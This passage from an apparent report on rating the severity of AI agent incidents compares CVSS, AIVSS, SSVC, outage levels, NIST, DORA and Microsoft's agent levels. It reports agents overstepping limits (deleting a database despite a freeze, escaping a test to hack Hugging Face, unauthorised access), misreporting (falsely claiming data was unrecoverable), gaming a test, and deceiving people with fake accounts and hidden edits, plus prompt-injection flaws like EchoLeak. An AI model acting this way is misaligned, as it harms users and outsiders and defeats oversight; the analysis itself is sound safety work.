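where *S* is the score from the table and Δᵢ is the drop in the table if group *i* moves to its next level. *d*ᵢ is how many steps the flaw lies below the worst case in that group, *D*ᵢ is the largest possible number of steps, and *k* is the number of groups that have a next level. The water agent is two steps below the worst case on privileges and one step below on confidentiality. Its final score is 6.9, which CVSS labels "medium".

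"Medium" seems too low a rating for a city losing its water, but the utility could change it by entering its own information. If its engineers judged that a shutdown would predictably cause major injuries, they could choose "safety", which would move the fourth group from its lowest level to its highest. Published scores rarely include such local knowledge, because vendors and public databases typically supply only the basic choices.

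### EchoLeak's two scores

SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* credits Aim Labs with discovering EchoLeak and describes it as a "zero-click" flaw, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything. CVSS was designed for this kind of case. An outsider could send the system something that made it do what its owner didn't want, and the vendor could fix the flaw.

Even so, its two CVSS scores differ. GCVE (2025) lists 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), both under version 3.1. The record has no score under version 4.0.

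| Choice in version 3.1 | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. Under the version 3.1 formula, NVD's score of 7.5 would rise to 8.6 if only the scope changed, or to 8.2 if only the integrity rating changed. Neither body made an obvious mistake. The public description of EchoLeak mentions only information disclosure, which may be why NVD recorded no loss of integrity.

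The disagreement over scope is likely to recur with agents. Copilot reads material that belongs to other programs, so it is unclear where the vulnerable system ends. Version 4.0 replaces scope with the separate ratings for subsequent systems, but the rater still has to draw the boundary. Under FIRST's guidance, a database used only by a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker. People also use their mailboxes without Copilot, so by that test a mailbox is probably a subsequent system, but another rater could reasonably treat the whole office suite as one product.

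The headline score of 9.3 also leaves out much of what Microsoft knew. Microsoft's full entry records that there was no proven exploit code and that an official fix existed, which would lower the score to 8.1 under the version 3.1 formula. The record labels Copilot an "exclusively hosted service", so Microsoft could fix it centrally without customers installing anything. A customer who saw only the "critical" rating might have looked for an update that didn't exist.

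EchoLeak's record also includes a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, well over a year after Microsoft announced the fix, the estimate was about 7%, higher than for 94% of scored flaws. Microsoft said no customers were affected, but the forecast and the two CVSS scores don't show this.

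### How AIVSS adds the agent

OWASP's AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent than in a passive program. For example, if an attacker can slip commands into a database query, a reporting tool might expose some data, but an agent could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts with the CVSS score and adds to it based on what the agent can do.

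In version 0.8, from March 2026, the rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column of the table has OWASP's ratings for the water agent.

| Factor | Scores 0 if the agent | Scores 1 if the agent | Water agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Always needs a person's approval | Acts alone in critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | Has read-only tools or none | Has broad, powerful tools | 1 |
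| Language | Takes only structured commands | Plans and acts on natural-language prompts | 0.5 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on broad signals from them | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves the same way every time | Varies widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Leaves a full record of its decisions | Leaves little trace of why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Has no memory | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
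| Identity | Has one fixed identity | Can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works in a complex group of agents | 1 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its tools or write and run code | 1 |

The formula is

uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*

AIVSS = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS 4.0 base score and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if no exploit is known. *M* is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. Raters set *T* to 0.97 and *M* to 1 unless they have a reason not to. OWASP justifies the high default for *T* by arguing that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into an attack when the exploit is just text.

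For the water agent, *B* is 6.9 and *F* is 7.5. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.26, which makes the total 9.16. That rounds to 9.2, which is "critical".

If the utility requires an engineer to approve every action, autonomy falls from 1 to 0, *F* falls to 6.5 and the score falls to 8.9. This changes the label to "high", but the drop is small given that the engineer could prevent the whole disaster.

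| Change to the water agent | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | Critical |
| A person approves every action (autonomy 0) | 8.9 | High |
| No known exploit (*T* = 0.5) | 8.1 | High |
| Partial safeguards (*M* = 0.83) | 7.6 | High |
| Strong safeguards (*M* = 0.67) | 6.1 | Medium |

The engineer's approval is also a safeguard. A rater who records it under *M* as a strong safeguard would get 6.1, and one who records it in both places would get 5.9. The same precaution therefore lowers the score by 0.3 points or by more than 3, depending on where the rater enters it.

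Small disagreements about the factors can matter too. OWASP gives the water agent a full point for self-modification because it overrides its safety configuration, although the rubric gives half a point to an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration. The full point for working with other agents is based on its links to "downstream physical infrastructure", which a stricter rater might count as half a point at most. Scoring both factors at half a point would also lower the score to 8.9. The same links seem to warrant an impact rating for subsequent systems in CVSS, where OWASP recorded none.

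### What the AIVSS formula does to the ranking

The uplift shrinks as the CVSS score, *B*, approaches 10. At the default settings, moving one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.097 × (10 − *B*) points, which is 0.77 points for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 but only 0.06 for one with a score of 9.4. AIVSS therefore adds almost no information about the agent when the flaw is already critical, which is probably when a security team would most want it.

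The formula also brings the scores of different flaws closer together. If two flaws are in the same agent and *F* is 7.5, the gap between their scores is only about 27% of the gap between their CVSS scores. At the default settings, any flaw in that agent gets at least 7.3, even if its CVSS score is close to zero, so a harmless-looking bug and a disastrous one would both be rated "high" or worse.

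CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten worked examples critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP sensibly tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, but a team that did so would have to give seven of the ten examples equal top priority.

As OWASP also states, the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order that CVSS gives, but it hardly does in these examples. The only changes are that a cascading failure, at 9.4, overtakes an impersonation attack, at 9.3, and that rounding creates one tie and breaks another.

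The safeguard multiplier has a much larger effect. Since the rest of the formula cannot exceed 10, a flaw with strong safeguards can never score above 6.7, or "medium". OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong safeguards can lower a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 to 6.6. There may be good reasons to lower the score of a well-protected system, but the result then measures the remaining risk rather than the severity of the flaw.

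OWASP's earlier version 0.5 already had ten factors, a CVSS baseline and a threat multiplier. Version 0.8 drops its section on using CVSS's own information about threats and local conditions. Both versions list the same ten risks in the same order, which version 0.5 presents as reflecting the scores and version 0.8 attributes to experts' assessment of severity. Version 0.8's scores don't match that order. The fourth risk on the list, the exploitation of systems that coordinate several agents, has the highest score, and the eighth, a compromised software supply chain, has the same score as the second.

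### Do the weights have empirical support?

Vulnerability scores such as CVSS don't fit what agents do very well. The ten factors in OWASP's formula have equal weight, so remembering things between sessions counts as much as acting without approval. OWASP's explanation gives no data to justify this. It describes 0.67, the lowest value of *M*, as a provisional figure that the formula's designers agreed on and intend to adjust as organisations report their experience. That is a fair way to start a standard, but it doesn't justify reporting scores to a decimal place.

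The formula also adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, even though half a point for tools and half a point for opacity have no common unit. OWASP acknowledges that the final scores are ordinal and warns users not to average them, but the same objection applies to the sum inside the formula.

Some harms may also count twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises both the CVSS rating for subsequent systems and the factors for tools and for other agents. Because of the non-determinism factor, an agent that falls for an attack every time scores lower than an otherwise identical agent that behaves unpredictably. A reliable attack is usually worse, though unpredictable behaviour is harder to test.

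CVSS has somewhat better support. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the version 3.1 equation against the opinions of 12 experts. The experts compared 66 types of vulnerability, which together covered 90% of the vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The team merged the experts' answers into one ranking and measured how far the official scores were from the nearest set of scores consistent with that ranking. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40.

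All 12 experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, so these results show that the equation reproduces its maintainers' judgement. They don't show that a flaw scored 9 does more damage than one scored 7, or that two people would make the same choices when scoring the same flaw. Version 4.0 calculates scores differently, so the figures don't apply to it.

The same test would be fairly easy to run on AIVSS. Experts could compare pairs of flaws in different agents without seeing the scores, and OWASP could then check whether the formula's scores match their judgments. A better test would compare the scores with losses from real incidents, but hardly any public records include those losses.

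### SSVC: a decision in place of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of arithmetic. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to a recommended action. In CISA's version, the questions are whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the organisation's work and the public's wellbeing depend on the system. The outcomes range from "track", for a flaw that can wait for routine updates, to "act", for one that needs fixing as soon as possible.

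CISA answers the first three questions in its entries for EchoLeak. The last answer depends on the organisation, so a hospital and a small design firm could get different recommendations from the same three answers, whereas both would start from the same CVSS score (9.3 or 7.5).

A decision tree makes trade-offs easier to see. If a team thinks flaws in life-support systems should always come first, it can write that rule into the tree, while a weighted sum makes this harder to guarantee. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* recasts CVSS as a set of decision tables that give a label such as "high" instead of a numerical score.

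SSVC still depends on judgement. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711*, a log of changes to EchoLeak's record, shows that CISA first rated the technical impact as "partial" on 11 June 2025. In GCVE's copy of the record, CISA's rating from 14 June is "total". Changing one answer can change the resulting action in a decision tree, just as it can change the score in a formula.

AIVSS 0.8 doesn't use SSVC in its formula. OWASP is developing a decision tree for agents and intends teams to use it with the score. The AIVSS label would describe how severe a flaw is, and the tree would help each organisation decide what to do about it. This division is sensible, but seven of OWASP's ten examples are "critical", so teams would have to rely mostly on the tree to prioritise flaws.

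### Where the fit breaks down

Vulnerability scores work best for agents when an outsider exploits a flaw that others could exploit again. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* describes a customer-service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders. If an attacker's message makes the chatbot misuse the tool, the flaw is much like a traditional one, and ordinary CVSS can score it. Intigriti makes its money from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound because the case involves an attacker, a way in, and data that the attacker shouldn't have seen.

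An attack on an agent might succeed only once in twenty attempts because the model responds differently each time. The complexity rating in CVSS covers only the defences that an attacker must get round and explicitly excludes the number of attempts, so this attack could get the same complexity rating as one that always works.

To score the Replit deletion with CVSS, a rater would have to decide how close the attacker was and what privileges the attacker needed, but there was no attacker. The rater could treat the agent as the attacker instead. Its privileges would then be high, because it already had enough access to delete the database, and high privileges lower a CVSS score. An agent's misuse of its access would therefore appear less severe when a user had given it more access.

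AIVSS has the same problem, even though OWASP clearly wants it to cover such failures. OWASP's description of tool misuse includes an agent that misunderstands an instruction to clear a cache and deletes the root directory, and a trading agent that misreads a prompt and makes unauthorised trades. But the formula starts with a CVSS score, and there is no obvious score to enter for a misunderstanding. If the rater enters 0 because there is no vulnerability, an agent with factors adding up to 7.5 gets 7.3 whether or not it did anything wrong.

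OWASP's worked examples avoid the problem by including an attacker. Eight of the ten scenarios describe one. In another, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them without extra scrutiny. That scenario mentions no attacker, but the explanation of its CVSS score refers to one with an ordinary user account. This may help assess how an outsider could exploit the weakness, but it doesn't measure how much damage the agent did by itself.

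A patch is also less likely to fix the underlying problem with an agent. Patching a vulnerable system typically makes it less vulnerable in future, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, and Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used. But the same paper places ShareLeak, a 2026 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, in the same category as EchoLeak, so closing one route doesn't stop agents from acting on untrusted data.

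When an agent misreads an instruction, there may be no specific flaw to patch. Engineers can take away its permission to delete live data, which limits the damage but doesn't stop it from misreading instructions. OWASP similarly recommends limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and memory when a flaw's AIVSS score comes mostly from the uplift, because patching the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. This advice is more useful than the score here, since it applies even if nobody can find a flaw.

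### The defenders' reply

People who work on CVSS could fairly object that most of these complaints are about things it was never meant to do. FIRST's user guide limits the base score to the severity of a vulnerability. The specification lists the number of customers affected, financial losses, threats to life or property and damage to reputation among the factors "outside the scope of CVSS", which organisations are supposed to consider separately. NVD likewise points out that a flaw should be listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability.

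It would be unreasonable to mark CVSS down for failing to count the customers who lost data, because it scores vulnerabilities rather than incidents. For example, a vendor can record whether a system's services would recover automatically, with help, or not at all, but this optional rating never changes the score. When scoring an incident like the Replit deletion, however, whether the data was recovered is one of the most important facts.

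The reply is weaker as a defence of AIVSS, because AIVSS lists failures without an attacker among its risks but its formula can't score them. The reply also doesn't justify copying a CVSS score into the severity field of an incident report. EchoLeak would be recorded as a 9.3 despite having no known victims, and the Replit deletion would have no score.

A better report would attach the CVSS score to the flaw, if there is one, and rate the incident separately. If attackers later used the same flaw against a hundred companies, one CVSS score would cover a hundred incidents, ranging from trivial to ruinous. Many of the failures in the Agent Incident Registry that involved no adversary would have no flaw to score.

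## Do outage and security-incident levels fit?

Operations and security teams rate events, so they can choose a level without first finding a flaw or an attacker. Many use SEV levels, which label how serious an outage is, usually with SEV-1 near the top. These suit the Replit deletion much better than CVSS does, mainly because losing a database is a familiar kind of accident.

### How a company assigns SEV levels

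GitLab, which hosts software projects for other companies, publishes its scheme in GitLab's *Incident Management*. It has four levels.

| Level | Effect on users | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, critical | Their own customers or output suffer | Service down, customer data loss, confirmed breach of sensitive data | All hands, immediately |
| S2, high | Disrupts their internal operations | Service unavailable for some customers, core function badly impaired | Assigned staff from several teams |
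| S3, medium | May hamper their internal operations | Slight slowdown, a non-critical feature working poorly | Staff diverted from other work |
| S4, low | May alter their internal operations | An inconvenience with a workaround | Standard procedures |

GitLab sets a severity level when an incident begins and revises it as more facts arrive. The level is based on the harm to users or the harm to GitLab's business, whichever is worse. It reflects the incident's greatest impact, so it doesn't fall when service is restored.

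The level also determines who responds and how soon. An S1 or S2 incident automatically pages the on-call engineer and blocks new deployments. An S1 also brings in infrastructure leaders, who keep the chief technology officer informed. Repairs for an S3 or S4 can wait until working hours.

Outage levels can also depend on how long a problem lasts. GitLab counts a service as degraded once its speed or error rate has missed its target for five minutes. PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, includes severe impairment "for a long time" among the signs of a SEV-1 in its *Severity Levels*. It tells responders who can't decide between two levels to pick the higher one and save the debate for the review afterwards.

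GitLab has a good rule of giving each near miss the level of the incident it would have caused, plus a near-miss label. If an expired password was all that prevented customer data from being deleted, the event would be an S1 near miss. This records the potential harm without implying that anyone lost data.

SEV levels are much less useful for comparing firms. Atlassian's *Understanding incident severity levels* advises companies to consider the size of their technical team, their on-call schedules and their quiet hours when they define levels. That is reasonable for planning shifts, but a SEV-1 at a start-up and a SEV-1 at a bank may not be equally bad. Atlassian mostly uses priority, its term for urgency, rather than severity.

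### NIST's categories and the US national score

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, from 2012, suggests three separate ratings for a security incident.

| Rating | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | None; low (less efficient); medium (some users lose a critical service); high (all users lose one) |
| Information impact | None; privacy breach; proprietary breach; integrity loss (someone changed or deleted sensitive or proprietary information) |
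| Recoverability | Regular (predictable with existing resources); supplemented (predictable with extra resources); extended (unpredictable); not recoverable |

A team can choose several information values at once, and the values are not ranked. Because the ratings are kept separate, the team doesn't have to decide how many hours of downtime equal one privacy breach. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) still lists all three among its example factors, along with the importance of the system, the stage of the activity and the type of attacker.

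An incident's priority depends partly on how easy it is to recover from. The 2012 guide calls an incident with high functional impact and easy recovery an ideal candidate for immediate action. If an attacker has already posted gigabytes of sensitive data online, the team may pass part of the work to a slower, more strategic group. This is sensible triage, because a faster response can't make the data private again. But using the order of response to rank severity would place a permanent leak below a repairable outage.

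US federal agencies send similar ratings to CISA. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in April 2017, require agencies to report an incident within one hour of identifying it. Agencies can give best estimates and update them later. CISA's analysts then score the incident on eight attributes. Three are versions of NIST's ratings. The other five are where in the network the activity occurred, what the activity was, who was behind it, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and how badly a total loss of the victim's services would hurt the country.

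The score is a weighted average from 0 to 100, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, and an average can hide a single terrible consequence. If all eight attributes had equal weight and could each earn up to 100 points, an incident with the worst possible rating for recoverability and zero for everything else would score only 12.5. The real weights may give such an incident a higher score, but outsiders can't check because the public calculator, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, uses "notional" settings that differ from the government's own.

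The score maps to seven priority levels, from "baseline – negligible" to "emergency". Their definitions mix severity with likelihood. A "low" incident is unlikely to affect public health, national security, the economy or public confidence, a "medium" one may affect them, and a "high" one is likely to have a demonstrable impact on them. The levels help a government decide where to send people, but they don't measure the harm done.

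### DORA's thresholds and the problem of root causes

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) gives financial firms numbers to work with. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, summarise its thresholds for technology incidents:

- **Clients:** more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients
- **Duration:** more than 24 hours
- **Geography:** at least two EU member states
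- **Cost:** more than €100,000

Firms must also add together incidents that have the same root cause. Suppose a bank has a million clients and its agent makes the same mistake on four days, affecting 30,000 different clients each time. No single day's total crosses the client threshold, but the combined total of 120,000 does. GitLab has a cruder version of this rule. If an S3 or S4 problem keeps recurring and requires weekend work, engineers combine the incidents into one S2.

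Adding incidents together is a good idea for agents because they can repeat a small mistake thousands of times, but it is hard to decide what the root cause was. Suppose the bank's agent sends a statement to the wrong client on Monday and cancels the wrong payment on Tuesday. The two incidents are unrelated if the causes are two badly worded prompts, but if the cause is "the model misreads instructions", they belong together, along with nearly every other mistake the agent makes. Gomez and colleagues propose three types of shared cause (technical, capability and contextual) with different time windows. This narrows the choice, though two analysts could still describe the same failure at different levels of generality and reach different totals.

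### Scoring the Replit deletion

Kumar and colleagues date the Replit deletion to July 2025 and say the agent had reportedly been told repeatedly not to make changes. The agent's false claim that the data couldn't be restored affects NIST's recoverability rating.

| Scheme | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | S1 | Customer data loss |
| Atlassian | SEV 1 | Customer data loss |
| PagerDuty | SEV-3, possibly SEV-2 | Most customers unaffected |
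| NIST, functional impact | Depends on which services used the database | Loss of a critical service would make it medium or high |
| NIST, information impact | Integrity loss | The agent deleted company data |
| NIST, recoverability | Not recoverable, later regular | The user restored the data |
| US national levels | Baseline | Very unlikely to affect the country |

The three company schemes disagree because PagerDuty's published table doesn't mention lost data. It ranks incidents mostly by how many customers can use the product, and this incident affected one customer's database. An employee could still make it a SEV-2 by deciding that it needed an incident response. PagerDuty notes that its public definitions are more generic than its internal ones and encourages other firms to write their own, so the omission may be easy to fix. But a firm that copied the table unchanged could treat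 a wiped database as a minor stability problem.

The ratings also depend on who assigns them. From Replit's perspective, one customer had lost data. That customer's firm, using GitLab's criteria, would rate the incident S1 if the database held its own customers' data or if the loss threatened the business.

NIST's recoverability rating works fairly well despite the agent's false claim, because a responder could change the rating from "not recoverable" to "regular". GitLab's rule would have kept the incident at S1 throughout, so together the two ratings show that the deletion was serious and that the data came back. The first estimate is a harder problem because it came from the agent. NIST tells responders to validate what people report and to ask how confident they are, but an agent's stated confidence is probably a poor guide just after it has deleted a database. It is better to try restoring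 a copy than to ask the agent whether a restore is possible.

CISA's version of the categories fits less well. Its list has no "integrity loss", so an incident in which data is deleted but not leaked would have to count as the "destruction" of a system. CISA's example of a destructive technique is overwriting the part of a disk that starts the computer, which is very different from deleting data with an ordinary database command.

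The fact that the agent acted against explicit instructions doesn't affect any of the ratings. Every row of the table would be the same if an engineer's faulty clean-up script had deleted the same database. That is correct for a measure of damage, and disobedience should be graded separately. NIST's guide has a place to record it, an attack vector called "improper usage" that covers an authorised user who breaks the organisation's rules. An agent with valid credentials that ignores a freeze fits this if the team treats the agent as a user. But the vector describes how an incident came about and doesn't change the three ratings.

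Leaving out the disobedience can also lead to a worse response. GitLab responds to an S1 by blocking deployments, which is a kind of freeze, and the Replit agent ignored a freeze. A responder who sees only "S1, customer data loss" might order another one and assume that the agent will comply, when revoking its access to the database would be safer.

### Harm while every service is running

Outage levels work best when something visibly stops. The Replit deletion was easy to notice, but AI services can also fail while appearing to work. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI services with an equal number from other cloud services. To study symptoms, causes and repairs,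 they read a smaller set of high-severity incidents that had detailed explanations.

| Measure | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents from monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
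| Incidents that engineers mitigated with improvised fixes | 22.4% | 54.7% |

The people who reported the 38.3% included Microsoft's engineers and customers. Immature products may explain much of the difference, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other systems. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long for AI services, according to the times in the table, although the paper also gives the ratio as 1.83.

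Among the high-severity AI incidents, 49.8% were mainly slow or degraded services, 35.7% were failed deployments, and 14.5% were invalid outputs. In the invalid-output incidents, the service returned a result without an error, but the content was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Faulty graphics chips, for example, could produce gibberish. Users often had to report these failures themselves. Two of the researchers labelled the symptoms independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They kept the best of several rounds, so the figure probably overstates their agreement, and it covers symptoms rather than severity.

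The 14.5% partly supports using SEV levels, because it shows that engineers will give a high level to an incident in which the service never stopped responding. But the set included only incidents that somebody had noticed and rated highly, so it can't show how many bad outputs went unnoticed.

The study covers cloud services that host and use AI models, not what agents do with their permissions. Agents probably make incidents harder to detect. One monitor in the study raises a high-severity alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. If an agent sends 10,000 refunds to the wrong accounts and every payment goes through, no calls fail, so the monitor raises no alarm. The same is true when a deletion succeeds.

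Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing, low-level harm across a large population. A SEV level for such harm would either stay on permanently, until everyone ignored it, or never come on at all. They propose tracking this harm the way financial firms track fraud, by comparing losses with a baseline and escalating when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For example, a firm could track how often people have to reverse its agent's actions and call an engineer when the rate doubles. A steady rate of harm would never trigger the alarm, so someone also has to decide whether the baseline is acceptable.

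### Outsiders and irreversible actions

Company schemes mostly count affected customers, but an agent can harm people who have no relationship with its operator. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases from that summer. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of these incidents went undetected for months.

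An AI company's own services could all be running normally during such an incident. Under GitLab's criteria, the company could still choose S1, but harm to people who weren't its customers would count only as far as it was likely to damage the company's own business. For example, a break-in at a famous firm would score higher than one at a small charity that never found out.

NIST's guidance is a little broader. The 2012 guide mentions that stolen data may belong to a partner organisation, and the 2025 revision tells organisations to take outsiders seriously when they report attacks coming from the organisation's systems. But the functional rating still measures the organisation's own services. CISA's national levels consider the public, but on such a large scale that one small firm's loss would barely affect the rating. An operator could fix this fairly easily by rating harm to outsiders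 in a separate row, on the same scale it uses for customers.

Duration is a poor guide to severity when the damage takes seconds. Suppose an agent sends €90,000 of a client's money to a fraudster. The transfer affects one client in one country, costs less than €100,000 and is over almost immediately, so it crosses none of DORA's thresholds, even if the money is never recovered. GitLab's five-minute test for a degraded service wouldn't detect it either. A scheme needs to account for how long the consequences will last, as well as how long the fault lasted. NIST's recoverability rating comes closest to doing this, but it measures the responders' work. Responders may restore a server in an afternoon, but a customer who missed a rent payment because of the outage may have problems for months.

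### Microsoft's levels for agents

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of a toolkit for governing agents, defines four incident levels adapted for them.

| Level | Definition | Examples | Respond within |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has caused or is causing harm | Unauthorised payments, leaked personal data, discriminatory decisions | 1 hour |
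| P1, high | The agent got round a policy and could cause harm | Kill switch failed, planted instructions worked | 4 hours |
| P2, medium | Unusual behaviour without confirmed harm | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the logs | 24 hours |
| P3, low | A configuration problem that affects no users | A badly configured rule | 1 week |

Responders also choose one of nine categories, such as hijacking, data leaks, unauthorised actions or failures that spread between agents. The Replit deletion would be a P0, categorised as an unauthorised action. The researchers' demonstration of EchoLeak would probably be a P1, because planted instructions worked but nobody confirmed any harm to customers.

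This solves several problems with outage levels. None of the definitions requires a service to stop, and "harm to individuals or systems" can include outsiders. A failed kill switch counts as serious even if the agent hasn't damaged anything yet. For a P0, responders shut the agent down, cut it off from the network and preserve its logs, which is much safer than asking it to respect another freeze. The instructions for a P1 are less clear. In one part of the workflow, responders use the kill switch, but in another they disable the affected rule or tool and make the agent read-only if possible.

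The largest weakness is that P0 has no minimum amount of harm. An unauthorised payment of €5 and the loss of a hospital's records both qualify, because the levels mostly reflect whether harm has happened, not how much. A busy shopping agent could generate several trivial P0s a day, and engineers would soon ignore them. Microsoft provides no data on how often teams assign each level or whether they agree on it. Its legal references also need checking, since it cites Article 62 of the EU's AI Act for a reporting duty that Gomez and colleagues place in Article 73.

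A team could reasonably use Microsoft's levels to decide how quickly to stop an agent, then rate the damage with NIST's categories and a count of the people affected, including outsiders. The €5 payment would still trigger a quick check of what the agent was doing, but it wouldn't appear in the annual figures alongside the hospital's records. Even the one-hour target for a P0 is too slow to prevent a two-second deletion, so limits on what an agent can delete must already be in place.

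## How should harm be scored when the agent works through a person?

Harm is human-mediated when a person takes the step that causes it because an agent misled, pressured or advised them. Limits on what an agent can delete do little good if the agent can persuade someone else to do the deleting. The severity of the harm depends partly on how careful, tired or lucky that person is, and it isn't obvious whether those factors should affect the score.

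### How agents cause harm through people

An agent can deceive or pressure a gatekeeper, someone whose approval it needs. In February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because contributions had to come from people. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and included claims he disputes. The database quotes the post as attributing his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple". Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying the agent had tried "to bully its way into your software by attacking my reputation".

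People can also act on wrong output without any pressure. The technology site Ars Technica covered the matplotlib story, then retracted its article because it had presented AI-generated text as direct quotes from Shambaugh. According to the AI Incident Database, an author said he had used an AI paraphrase of the source text by mistake. People published the wrong words that the AI tool had produced. Such cases are common enough that the Agent Incident Registry has a separate label for them.

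Careless approvals are much harder to document. A user who gets forty permission requests in an afternoon might stop reading them and approve one that deletes a folder. Kumar and colleagues' core records include only one real-world attack and one failure without an adversary in which the agent needed approval for its actions. Approval may prevent most accidents, but people who click "yes" without reading probably blame themselves and tell nobody.

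The slowest way for an agent to cause harm through a person is to influence them over many exchanges. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who adopted, and then acted on, conspiracy theories that Anthropic's Claude had endorsed. Others sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The most serious allegations concern deaths. The Australian Psychological Society mentions a lawsuit in which the family of a US high school student alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. These cases involve chatbots, which may have no tools, but an agent that talks to people for months raises the same scoring problem.

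### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The best-documented attempt to manipulate a gatekeeper took place during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI was checking how well AI agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

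Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions reached real people but happened during a test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody could buy the models in that configuration.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that it wrongly believed was connected to its task. It submitted the code and invented several people to support it. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay one invented reviewer's comment by a few minutes so it would look independent. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent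 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

Sinan Can Demir, a student whom Reuters (2026) interviewed, challenged it. Demir was looking for projects to improve his CV after more than 20 internship rejections. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted that he was wrong, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions and maintained his objection. The project's creator then rejected the code.

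AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some of the agent's actions had limited effects. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. The Record notes that the agent relied mainly on deceiving people, unlike the agents in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in the preceding weeks.

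Two follow-up investigations came out in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the actions affected real people and organisations. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the model continued after being told its targets were real, and that faulty instructions had made the task very hard or impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

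*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

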